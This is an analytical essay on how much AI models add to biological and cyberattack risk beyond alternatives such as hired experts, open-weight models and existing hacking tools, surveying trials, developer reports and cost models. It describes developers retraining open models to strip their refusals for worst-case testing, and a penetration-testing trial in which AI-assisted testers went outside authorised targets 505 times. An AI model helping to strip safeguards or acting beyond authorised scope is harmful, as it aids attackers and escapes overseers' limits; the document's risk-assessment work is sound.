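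The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists and years to work on biological weapons. Bleek calls its programme the most extensive by any non-state group known at the time in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. A US congressional report hosted by the Federation of American Scientists lists physicists, an organic chemist and a heart specialist among its recruits.

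The cult's biological attacks seem to have harmed nobody. It sprayed large quantities of what it hoped was botulinum toxin, then of anthrax bacteria, and members who accidentally exposed themselves didn't fall ill. Bleek thinks the attacks most likely failed because the cult never obtained a dangerous strain of either organism, though it made so many other mistakes that it would probably have failed anyway.

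The head of the cult's biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and done doctoral work in virology. But both main projects used bacteria, which he had little experience of growing. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), this mismatch was stressed by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whose team interviewed cult members. He thought someone with the right training could make a chemical weapon by following a recipe, whereas growing bacteria required hands-on experience. The cult did make the nerve agent sarin, and its two best-known sarin attacks killed 20 people by CNAS's count.

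An attacker who lacks expertise will struggle to choose the right expert. Someone who doesn't know how virology differs from bacteriology might hire a virologist for work that needs a bacteriologist. Such an attacker will also struggle to tell whether the work is going well, especially if the people doing it exaggerate their progress, as Aum's senior members often did to please their leader. Models can give wrong answers too, but an attacker can easily put the same question to several models, whereas consulting a second expert means letting another person in on the secret.

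Aum kept its secrets in ways that an attacker who hires a stranger couldn't easily copy. Its scientists were believers, and about a dozen members of the inner circle had committed crimes together, which made it hard for any of them to leave. In 1989, the cult killed a member who tried to leave. Even so, fear of discovery delayed the programme. After police arrested three of its leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. It didn't resume the biological work until 1992.

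*Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) takes the cult's failure as evidence that biological attacks on this scale are harder than many people had claimed. Bleek broadly agrees but blames the cult's bungling as much as the difficulty of the task, and warns that a later group might be more competent. We can't estimate from one unusual cult how often a well-chosen expert would succeed.

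State programmes had better experts and still took years. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, describes the Soviet Union's effort to produce an anthrax weapon at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, using a design from a Russian institute. The staff had samples and detailed instructions, but took five years to produce the weapon. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the Russian institute came to work with them, and adapting the process to the new site took three years of experiments.

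In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she says that leading virologists at Vector, a Soviet laboratory founded in the 1970s, needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced weapons scientists to train them. American weapons scientists, who had started without such teachers, told her they needed about two decades.

She also asked former weapons scientists from both countries whether terrorists could make a biological weapon. They first said it would be easy. When she had them go through the work stage by stage, they kept naming further skills the terrorists would need, and eventually agreed that it would be much harder than they had thought. If she is right that no one person has all the necessary skills, hiring a single expert, or using a model that replaces only that expert, would rarely be enough.

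### Is tacit knowledge a strong barrier?

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley applies the same argument to AI. A model can provide written instructions, but not the tacit knowledge that people pick up by working beside someone who has it. Some of that knowledge is shared across a team and tends to disappear when the team breaks up. A beginner also can't tell when a model's advice is wrong. Even correct instructions need adjusting to local equipment and conditions, and producing an organism is only one stage in making a weapon.

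Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, published by SecureBio in October 2026, reply that this argument treats easy and difficult skills as a single barrier. They arrange the skills by how long each takes to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
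| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic skills, so a lack of laboratory experience offers weak protection. They point out that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, an international competition in engineering living things. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, because it often requires years of practice and access to a mentor.

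Both sides think that some skills take years to acquire, but they disagree about whether an attacker needs those skills. Their evidence comes from different kinds of work. The Soviet programme wanted reliable military weapons in large quantities, which a small group might not need. Students learn from teachers, use tested procedures, and can openly ask for help when something goes wrong. Many people graduate in biology, so basic skills are common, but those skills may not be enough to make a weapon.

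Active Site's laboratory trial gives each side some support. Many of the controls taught themselves to grow human cells, which fits Jia and colleagues' view of basic skills. But few completed all the core tasks, and those tasks are only part of the work of making a weapon. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models gave wrong advice, which supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that beginners can't judge what a model tells them, though her argument may weaken as models make fewer mistakes.

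Developers can use the distinction between easy and difficult skills to help decide what to restrict. If a model refuses to explain a basic technique, an attacker can learn it from a video, a textbook or a few weeks of practice, so refusing prevents little and gets in the way of many students. If an attacker needs to work out why an unfamiliar experiment failed, the alternative to a capable model may be a specialist who would refuse the job and call the police. Restricting that help can prevent much more, provided no other available model gives it. For skills that depend on watching and correcting someone's hands, an expert in the room probably still has an advantage over a model.

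### A trial with a paid expert

Researchers could compare a model with a hired expert by running a trial with three groups. One would have only the web, another would have the web and an unrestricted model, and the last would have the web and a budget for hiring an adviser. The researchers would record each group's success rate, what the adviser cost, how long participants took to find one and how many mistakes the adviser caught. They would also have to decide whether advisers could do the work themselves, as a real accomplice might.

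Suppose 20% of people succeed with the web, 30% with the model and 35% with an adviser. If every attacker could hire an adviser, a safeguard on the model would prevent no successes. But advisers in a trial know that the work is legal, so almost none would refuse or report it. If only 10% of real attackers could find a willing adviser, a perfect safeguard would still prevent nine successes per 100 attackers, compared with ten if nobody could find one. The share of attackers who can hire an adviser matters far more here than how good the adviser is.

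Measuring that share would mean making realistic illegal offers to real experts. Mirian and colleagues could do this for email hacking because they owned the target accounts, had Google's written permission and consulted lawyers beforehand. They also kept the services' names secret to avoid advertising the effective ones. In biology, researchers would have to deceive scientists about a possible mass killing, and a scientist who reported the offer might set off a real police investigation. A survey could instead ask scientists how they would respond to such an offer, but few people would admit that they might accept. Publishing a high acceptance rate could also encourage attackers to try.

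## How good a substitute are open-weight models?

An attacker who downloads an open-weight model doesn't need a willing accomplice, and no developer can take the model away. In the worked example, the task took 160 hours with the substitute and 100 with the unrestricted model. How well a real open-weight model substitutes for a closed one depends on what it can do, how much later it appears and what an attacker needs to run it.

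Much of the evidence comes from companies deciding whether to release their own open-weight models. To learn how much a release would add to what attackers can already download, they test the rival open-weight models that a blocked attacker might turn to.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous version of it that it could (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Developers of earlier open models had often estimated the danger by counting how many unsafe requests the model refused. Refusal counts are of little use for judging an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can train it further.

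They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could retrain an existing model but couldn't build an equally good one from scratch. They produced a version that refused almost nothing, then trained it further in biology and in using a web browser.

OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) to estimate what releasing gpt-oss would add. It also compared the retrained model with a version of its closed model o3 that doesn't refuse requests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold for biology, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. If the retrained gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it was probably below the threshold too.

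| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against open models | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | About equal to Kimi K2 | One point higher |
| Finding errors in published procedures | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 | Lower |
| Long written answers about biological threats | No clear difference from any of the three | Lower |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Significantly better | Lower |
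| Four tests from SecureBio | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 | About equal on average |

Wallace and colleagues tested the ordinary gpt-oss without a browser and found that another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological help available but wouldn't advance it much, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped, and gpt-oss still performed worse than o3.

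The comparison had errors in both directions. OpenAI didn't retrain the rival models, so it underestimated what an attacker could get from them and probably overestimated what gpt-oss would add. But OpenAI used fairly little training data and simple software tools, so a determined attacker might have gotten more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did.

OpenAI had also cut several biology datasets by about half when it first trained gpt-oss. This seems to have achieved little, since the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same cut.

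Wallace and colleagues also warned about risk creep across a series of open releases, and advised companies to consider absolute risk as well.

### Beam and its twelve rivals

In November 2026, the US company Reflection released Beam, an open-weight model built mainly for programming and other long tasks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates it "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The rating means the model does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders, and does not materially expand threats "relative to comparable open-weight models".

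Reflection compared Beam with twelve other open models, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and gpt-oss. In biology, Beam's rank among the 13 varied a lot:

- It came first on a test of laboratory work with human pathogens, with 61%, though only one point separated the top five models.
- It tied for third on a virology test, with 52%.
- It came eighth on general molecular biology and eighth on advanced research problems.
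- It came eleventh on two computer-based tasks that required many steps and several software tools.

These results support the claim that Beam adds little to the biological knowledge already available in open models, but they don't show that this knowledge is harmless. All 13 models beat the expert reference score of 31% on the pathogen test. The weakness of a post-AI baseline is that a new model can be rated "Limited" if it merely matches competing models, however dangerous those models are.

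Unlike Reflection, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a fixed threshold as well as with rival models. It also tested a version that no longer refused requests, whereas Reflection's account of its biology tests mentions no such version of Beam.

### A trial without a no-AI group

Reflection also ran a trial with 20 people who had no background in science or engineering and at most an undergraduate education. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. They had five hours to plan how to make a dangerous influenza virus in a laboratory, using only their assigned model. A specialist scored each plan on 14 weighted criteria.

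The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, and without that person the group's average would have been about 1.1.

Reflection saw slight evidence that Beam was safer than Kimi K3, but acknowledged that the difference wasn't statistically significant. It concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift in biology.

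The second conclusion doesn't follow, because nobody in the trial worked without AI. The trial could compare Beam with Kimi K3 but couldn't measure the uplift of either. Kimi K3 gave one novice in ten a great deal of help if the person who scored 56 would have scored zero with only a search engine, but none if that person would have scored 56 anyway.

The many zeros do limit how large the average uplift in this sample could have been. A group without AI couldn't have scored below zero, so the uplift can't have been larger than the average score. But ten people is a very small sample. Even if 40% of such novices could score above zero with Beam, a group of ten would include at most one of them about 5% of the time. Five hours may also have been too short for almost anyone to make progress, in which case the trial wouldn't have detected help that matters over several weeks.

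Even the comparison between the two models is hard to interpret. Beam scored slightly higher than Kimi K3 on the virology and pathogen tests, yet its users did worse, possibly because Beam refused more often. In a separate test of high-risk biology requests, Beam refused about 65% and Kimi K3 no more than 36%. If refusals explain the result, Beam's safety advantage would disappear for an attacker using a copy modified to refuse less.

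Reflection could have learned more by adding a group with only web access and by testing versions of both models that don't refuse. It would also have needed many more participants. A trial needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 20% of participants scoring above zero.

### How many months behind?

Open-weight models tend to reach a given level some months after closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this delay by taking an open model's score on a general index and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best US open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

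Other researchers get different answers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, but six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a model released in June 2026, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates that model's overall ability on par with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, an advocate of open models, compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete. *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with public questions from those with private ones.

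| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, December 2026 | 93 days (177 for the best US open model) |
| Epoch AI | General index, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks, September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 in June 2026 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 | About 8 months |
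| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 tests of various abilities | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Part of the disagreement is about timing, because the gap grows by a day every day between open releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind by December 3.

Open models also look further behind on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because developers tune them to do well on public questions or train on those questions by accident. For example, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.2's programming ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test.

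Open models also come closer to closed models on short questions than on long tasks. GLM-5.2 scored 91% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 93% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On rewriting whole programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. An attacker may therefore lose little by switching to an open model for a single question, but a lot if they need help throughout a long project.

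### The gap in biology

None of these trackers gives a gap in months for biology, so an analyst has to estimate it from other evidence. In OpenAI's August 2025 test, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well on SecureBio's tests as o3, which had come out 16 weeks earlier. That suggests a gap of about four months for an attacker who can do the retraining, if no earlier closed model had done as well.

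General rankings are a poor guide to how good a substitute a model is. Epoch AI gives the ordinary gpt-oss a general score of 141 and DeepSeek R1-0528 a score of 142, with wide margins of error, but gpt-oss did significantly better at troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures.

By late 2026, open models scored well on written biology questions. In Reflection's tests, at least six of them scored above 50% on the virology questions, while human experts scored 21%. o3 had stood out in 2025 for similar performance. Open models are plausibly a few months behind closed ones on written questions, but the gap may be longer for practical work. Active Site's laboratory trial and the Los Alamos pilot used only closed models, so they don't show whether a novice would do worse with an open one.

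### A safeguard whose value runs out

If an open model will eventually match a closed one, a safeguard on the closed model prevents successful attacks only until then. Suppose the 100 attackers in the worked example represent one year's attempts, spread evenly over the year. With no substitute available, a very strong safeguard prevents 45 successes a year. If an equally capable open-weight model without effective safeguards arrives after six months and everyone can use it, the safeguard prevents 22.5 successes in the first half of the year and none after that.

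If the open model arrives after L months, the safeguard prevents this many successes in total:

successes prevented = 45 × L / 12

The safeguard prevents about 11 successes if open models are three months behind, and 30 if they are eight months behind. The disagreement over the size of this gap can therefore change the safeguard's estimated value almost threefold.

Safeguards on each more capable closed model provide a new period of protection, but only against the extra help that model gives. If last year's closed model was already good enough for a particular attack and an open model now matches it, safeguards on this year's model prevent that attack only if the new model would make the attack much easier.

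In the example, the safeguard would keep blocking legitimate biologists after the open model arrived but would prevent no attacks, so the developer would have good reason to relax it. The earlier concern about removing a rival's reason to improve is weaker here, because nobody can add a safeguard to copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. But the developer would need good evidence that the open model was as useful to attackers.

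### Using the delay to build other defences

A safeguard that lasts only a few months may still be worth having if others use the time to prepare. Policy researcher Helen Toner calls the interval between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. On this view, dangerous capabilities will spread as they become cheaper to reproduce, and governments and companies should use the interval to make society harder to attack. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) similarly describes the gap as advance notice of when the most advanced capabilities will be available without a closed developer's safeguards.

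The buffer matters most when attackers are patient. The figure of 22.5 assumes that the attackers blocked in the first six months give up for good. If they all wait for the open model instead and nothing else changes, they all succeed later, and the safeguard has only delayed their attacks. A defence that stops half of otherwise successful attacks would prevent about 11 of these, but only if it is ready before they happen.

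A buffer of three to eight months gives governments little time to prepare. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year, so if a government waited for a similar trial before acting, the buffer could end before the results arrived. Governments have to start preparing based on quicker, less certain evidence, such as tests of the closed model before its release.

Developers could give defenders more time to prepare by telling them about dangerous capabilities as soon as they appear in internal models. Raschka notes that companies may reach a given score privately before any public model does. The attacker's delay would still depend on when an open model becomes available, so warning defenders early would not mean restricting legitimate users for longer.

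The countermeasures in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey included keeping leading models closed and screening DNA orders. If some developers kept releasing open models, the benefit of keeping the leading models closed would shrink as the open ones caught up, but DNA screening would still work. Keeping the leading models closed for a while would be more useful if governments introduced screening in the meantime.

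### Hardware, skill and weaker answers

Real open-weight models are harder to use than the perfect substitute we have assumed so far. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, storing them takes about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. CAISI ran GLM-5.2, a smaller model, on data-centre chips.

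The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* concludes that misuse of the largest open models is more likely to come from well-resourced attackers, because running and retraining these models takes substantial computing power and expertise. But once one person has retrained a model, they can share the modified copy with people who couldn't have made it.

An attacker can also avoid the hardware problem by paying a company to run the open model. The molecular biology comparison on bede.im used a hosted service this way, and all nine runs, including those with Anthropic's models, cost $4.59 in total. That is worth about 11 minutes to an attacker who values an hour at $25. But the hosting company may be able to see the requests and report them, so hardware is mainly a barrier to attackers who want privacy.

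The hardware barrier also falls with time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best models from a year earlier or less. A safeguard could therefore lose its value against well-equipped attackers first and against people with home computers later.

Suppose that 40% of attackers in the example can use the large open model when it arrives after six months, and that they are as persistent as the rest. From then on, 20 attackers a year succeed with it and three succeed without AI, so the safeguard still prevents 27 successes a year. Over the first year it prevents 36, compared with 22.5 if every attacker could switch to the open model. If a small model that anyone can run matches the closed model after a year, the safeguard prevents no further successes.

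A model that knows no more than its rivals but costs much less to run could increase the number of attackers able to switch, and tests of capability alone can miss this. Reflection says Beam runs on a quarter to a third of the computing that many models of its class need. Reflection found no gain in accessibility, but its 20-person trial gave both groups ready access to a model, so the trial couldn't have detected a gain from cheaper computing. Wallace and colleagues noted that their scores left out some factors, including how easy a model is to run and retrain.

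Open-weight models have safeguards too, but people who run the models can remove them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models it tested, but much more often than US models. CAISI measured how detailed the answers were, not whether they were correct.

Open-weight models' weaker performance is a more serious limitation, but it may not last. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found in July that Kimi K3 was significantly worse than the latest closed models at cyber tasks. By November, the weights of Kimi K3's successor were public, and UK AISI found that the successor performed about as well in three simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June.

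How much an unreliable model helps depends on whether the attacker can recognise a good answer. On a task of designing DNA fragments, Beam succeeded in 82% of its completed attempts, but it solved each of the ten problems at least once in three tries. A trained biologist who can check the results might get nearly the full benefit by asking again when an answer is wrong. A novice may not know which answer to trust, so a less reliable open model is a worse substitute for a novice than for an expert.

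The September 2026 comparison on bede.im used only one question, but it points to the same problem. The open models scored from 60% to 85%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro got both the lowest and the highest score, depending on the effort level its user set. Every answer was factually accurate. The weaker ones repeated mistaken claims from published studies, and a beginner would probably have missed the mistakes too.

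An attacker may also get more from using an unrestricted weak model and a safeguarded strong one together than from using either alone.

### When an open release might be worth its cost

Some of the people most worried about losing control of advanced AI are not convinced that developers should stop open releases once models can help amateurs with biological weapons, even if those releases shorten the useful life of other developers' safeguards. They accept that such a release could kill many people but think it might prevent a larger disaster.

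The harm could be very great. Suppose releasing the first open model at this level raised the yearly chance of a pandemic by 0.3 percentage points, compared with a world where such models stayed closed and well guarded. If the pandemic would kill 30 million people, the release would cause an expected 90,000 deaths a year.

The possible benefit is that researchers outside the leading companies could examine the model's internals, retrain it freely and learn how to control its successors. The public might also take AI's dangers more seriously after seeing what the model could do. If these effects lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by 0.01 percentage points, they would save about 800,000 lives in expectation, which equals nearly nine years of the added pandemic deaths.

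Nobody can measure a change that small, or even be sure of its direction. An open release also helps people build more powerful AI, which could bring the larger disaster closer. Much safety research uses open models far smaller than the leading ones, so releasing the most capable models may add little. Companies could provide some of the same benefit by giving outside researchers deeper access to closed models. The argument also gets weaker as models improve, because releasing a model that could help design new pathogens or greatly speed up AI research would do far more damage.

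The estimated harm is nearly as uncertain. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the added risk was 0.95 percentage points a year if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That is about three times the increase assumed here. But the survey counted any human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The added toll would be 950 lives a year if each epidemic killed 100,000 people, and 285,000 if each killed 30 million. The estimate therefore depends mostly on how often an epidemic becomes a global catastrophe, which laboratory trials of novices can't measure.

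Both the harm and the benefit of open-weight releases come mainly from the first model to reach a given level of capability. If an equally capable open model is already available, a second release gives attackers and safety researchers little they don't already have, unless the new model is easier to run.

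## How is the alternative estimated for cyberattacks?

Someone who wants to break into a computer usually has more alternatives to an AI model than someone who wants to make a biological virus. Free software already scans networks, tries known flaws and helps an intruder move between machines, and much of it exists because defenders use it to test their own systems. An attacker without a model still has far better tools than a search engine.

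Analysts can measure more about cyberattacks than about biological attacks. A ransomware group, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, may attempt hundreds of break-ins a year, whereas biological attacks are so rare that estimates of them rest mostly on judgement. Researchers can also let volunteers attack a network built for the purpose, so a cyber trial can come closer to the real task than a biology trial can. But records of real cyberattacks have gaps, because attackers say little about their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations.

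Attackers range from hobbyists who send phishing emails to state agencies that write their own tools, and defenders use the same AI models they do. Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, studied 58 people and found that those working with AI raised fewer false alarms about phishing and missed fewer intrusions. Refusing security questions can therefore take help away from defenders as well as attackers.

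### What AI adds at each stage

One way to compare AI with existing tools is to split an attack into stages. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) uses seven, from gathering information about the target to achieving the attacker's final aim. Guo, Potter and colleagues searched research papers and incident reports, then gave AI's effect at each stage one of four ratings: no demonstrated effect, appearing only in research, appearing in some real attacks, or appearing in real attacks on a large scale. They rated the first six stages as appearing in some real attacks and the last as appearing in real attacks on a large scale.

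Guo and colleagues define marginal risk as the threats AI creates or amplifies beyond traditional attack methods, so their baseline is existing attack software. But their ratings are based on where people have used AI, and don't measure how much better it worked than the software it replaced. If a criminal asks a chatbot for a script that a free tool already contains, the case counts as real-world use, even though refusing the request would not have prevented any harm.

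They also cite studies in which social engineering, or tricking people into giving up money or access, rose by 135% after people began using ChatGPT. That figure compares two dates, and other things changed between them. Guo and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with incident reports. Most disclose only the final damage, so readers can't tell what AI contributed.

Splitting up the attack is still worthwhile, because the next-best alternative differs from stage to stage. An attacker who can't get AI help with scanning a network can run a free scanner, but one who is inside an unfamiliar network and doesn't know what to do next may need help from a skilled person.

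### What the hard stages cost

Cost estimates show which stages hold attackers back. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) asked ten offensive security experts at Google what it would take to repeat 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. For each stage, the experts estimated the days of labour and direct expenses that a Google security specialist of median skill would need "without using AI tools". The researchers converted the labour into money at $500,000 a year.

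| Stage | Average share of total cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the attack software | 36% | $206,700 |
| Gathering information | 19% | $44,800 |
| Achieving the final aim | 18% | $525,000 |
| Exploiting the flaw | 10% | $19,300 |
| Delivering the attack | 8% | $15,800 |
| Controlling the compromised machines | 6% | $17,300 |
| Installing software on them | 3% | $8,300 |

One attack, SolarWinds, accounts for most of the $525,000. Without it, the average cost of that stage falls to $16,500 and its share to 11%.

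For an attack with these average cost shares, a model that halved the cost of preparing the software would cut the total cost by 18%, while one that made installation free would cut it by only 3%. A model can therefore score very well on a test of one skill but barely reduce the total cost of an attack.

This framework measures savings relative to a specialist without AI. To measure a safeguard's effect, an analyst would also need the savings from the next-best model. If an open-weight model cut the cost of preparing the software by 40% and a closed one cut it by 50%, a perfect safeguard on the closed model would remove savings worth only 3.6% of the total cost.

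The dollar figures are hard to apply to criminals, who may earn far less than Google's staff. They also can't represent a stage that an attacker lacks the skill to complete at any price. The paper reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges, but this is weak evidence of what models can do in late 2026, and the paper doesn't report a measured saving for any model.

### Counting attackers and attempts

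The research organisation SaferAI goes further and estimates damage. For each of nine types of attack, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* multiplies four quantities, first without AI and then with it:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

One of the nine covers ransomware attacks on companies with 75 to 250 employees. The attackers are groups of about ten people who work as affiliates, meaning they use a larger gang's ransomware and share the profits. SaferAI estimated their number by starting with the affiliates of eight gangs and narrowing that list down.

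| Who remains | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| All affiliates | 3 gangs × 150 + 5 gangs × 50 | 700 |
| Groups of about ten people | One third, rounded down | 200 |
| Those that attack companies of this size | 40% of 200 | 80 |
| Those that both lock files and steal copies | 40% of 80 | 32 |
| Those that get in through a flaw in internet-facing software | 29% of 32 | About 10 |

To estimate the number of attempts, SaferAI assumed that half of them fail after one day's work, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten days and may succeed:

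0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 10 = 4.25 person-days per attempt

SaferAI rounded this up to five. If six of the ten members work on attacks five days a week, the group could make six attempts a week. SaferAI thought a group this small would struggle to do that, so it assumed three a week, or about 150 a year. Historical data suggested 350 a year, and SaferAI chose 200 as the most likely figure. At that rate, ten groups would make 2,000 attempts a year.

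The baseline represents ordinary criminals just before AI became useful to them. SaferAI assumes that any model they have is too weak to solve even the easiest hacking task it considers. They can still use free attack software and the gang's ransomware, and they can buy a ready-made way to exploit a flaw, which might cost $10,000 to $50,000.

Even with good records, this estimate is fragile. The figure of 40% for groups that both lock and steal files comes from one source, while others found data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases. Some of those cases involved theft alone, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but if 90% of the groups did both, about 21 would remain instead of ten. SaferAI's own estimate ranges from one group to 40.

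Estimating the effect of AI is harder still. For the ransomware scenario, nine security experts judged how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular hacking tasks. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used a language model playing five imaginary experts. When the human and imaginary experts estimated the same scenario, the humans predicted much larger increases in risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

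With the best AI of October 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in two. SaferAI attributes the decreases partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools might slow down or mislead skilled attackers, and partly to their giving narrower ranges than those in the baseline. The second cause is a flaw in the method rather than an effect of AI. SaferAI advises against using its exact numbers to make decisions.

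The calculation also leaves out safeguards, because SaferAI assumes that attackers have full access to the model. SaferAI suggests that a later version could multiply by the chance that attackers get access. That would repeat the problem in Clymer and colleagues' equations unless the analyst also decided what attackers would use instead if they were blocked.

LockBit, a gang with about 190 affiliates, had more than 2,500 victims over four years, or about three per affiliate per year. If each affiliate made 200 attempts a year, about 1.6% succeeded, or 32 in every 2,000. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an unrestricted closed model would double those 32 successes to 64, an open-weight model would raise them to 48, and a safeguard keeps three quarters of attackers away from the closed model.

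If blocked attackers go back to working without AI, 40 attacks succeed and the safeguard prevents 24. If they use the open-weight model instead, 52 succeed and the safeguard prevents 12. Changing the baseline from no AI to the open-weight model alone halves the safeguard's estimated value.

### A trial with attack tools in the control arm

SaferAI had to ask experts what a test score means for real attacks because trials with people are scarce. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports one such trial with 40 penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. The researchers paired testers with similar experience and randomly gave one member of each pair access to a model.

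Each tester had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network. The control group had Kali, a free operating system with many security tools, but no language model. The other group also had Claude Code, a programming assistant, running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Independent experts rated the severity of each weakness a tester demonstrated, and more severe weaknesses earned more points.

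| | With the model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Weaknesses found, on average | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Testers who got results inside the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Highest individual score | 135 | 158 |

The tester with the model did better than their partner in 18 of the 20 pairs, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the effect is less certain. The two groups' rates of reaching the internal network differed by 50 percentage points, but with 20 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 75 points.

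All 40 testers broke into the outward-facing part of the network, so existing tools were enough for that stage. The model made a difference deeper in the network, but the best tester worked without it, which fits the idea that a very skilled attacker loses less when a model refuses to help.

This result is clearer than those of the laboratory trials in biology, and the control arm had much better tools than a search engine. But the testers were experienced, so the trial doesn't show what a beginner could do. They also had permission to attack only certain targets. Those with the model went outside the authorised targets 505 times, compared with eight times in the control arm. That is a serious fault in a tester but might not matter to a criminal.

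The choice of model matters most for estimating alternatives. Yu and colleagues picked the DeepSeek model partly because it could support authorised testing without frequent interruptions for safety reasons. It is the kind of model someone might turn to after a stricter one refused. The trial therefore showed that a fairly permissive substitute adds a lot to existing tools.

If attackers can switch to the DeepSeek model, a safeguard on a better closed model could block only the extra help the closed model would give them. The trial didn't measure how much extra help that is.

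A control group without AI also no longer reflects normal practice. In a survey of 167 people with penetration-testing experience, Yu and colleagues found that 95% had used language models for this work in the previous year. The respondents came from online security communities and may be more eager than most to try new tools.

Two other recent studies of people hacking with AI had no comparison group, so they can't show how well the same people would have done with ordinary tools. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed a 24-hour contest and gave every participant an AI assistant. Schachner (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, followed a single student who had never hacked before.

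Tests of a model working alone have the same limitation, and a single run can also mislead. Yu and colleagues let their AI system attack the network alone. It scored 76, higher than the average tester who had its help, but never got into the internal network. They conclude that people and models together can achieve what neither easily achieves alone. That may be right, but they describe only one run of the system alone. Seven of the 20 assisted testers also failed to get in, so a system as capable as they were would fail about a third of the time.

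### Were the open models shown where to look?

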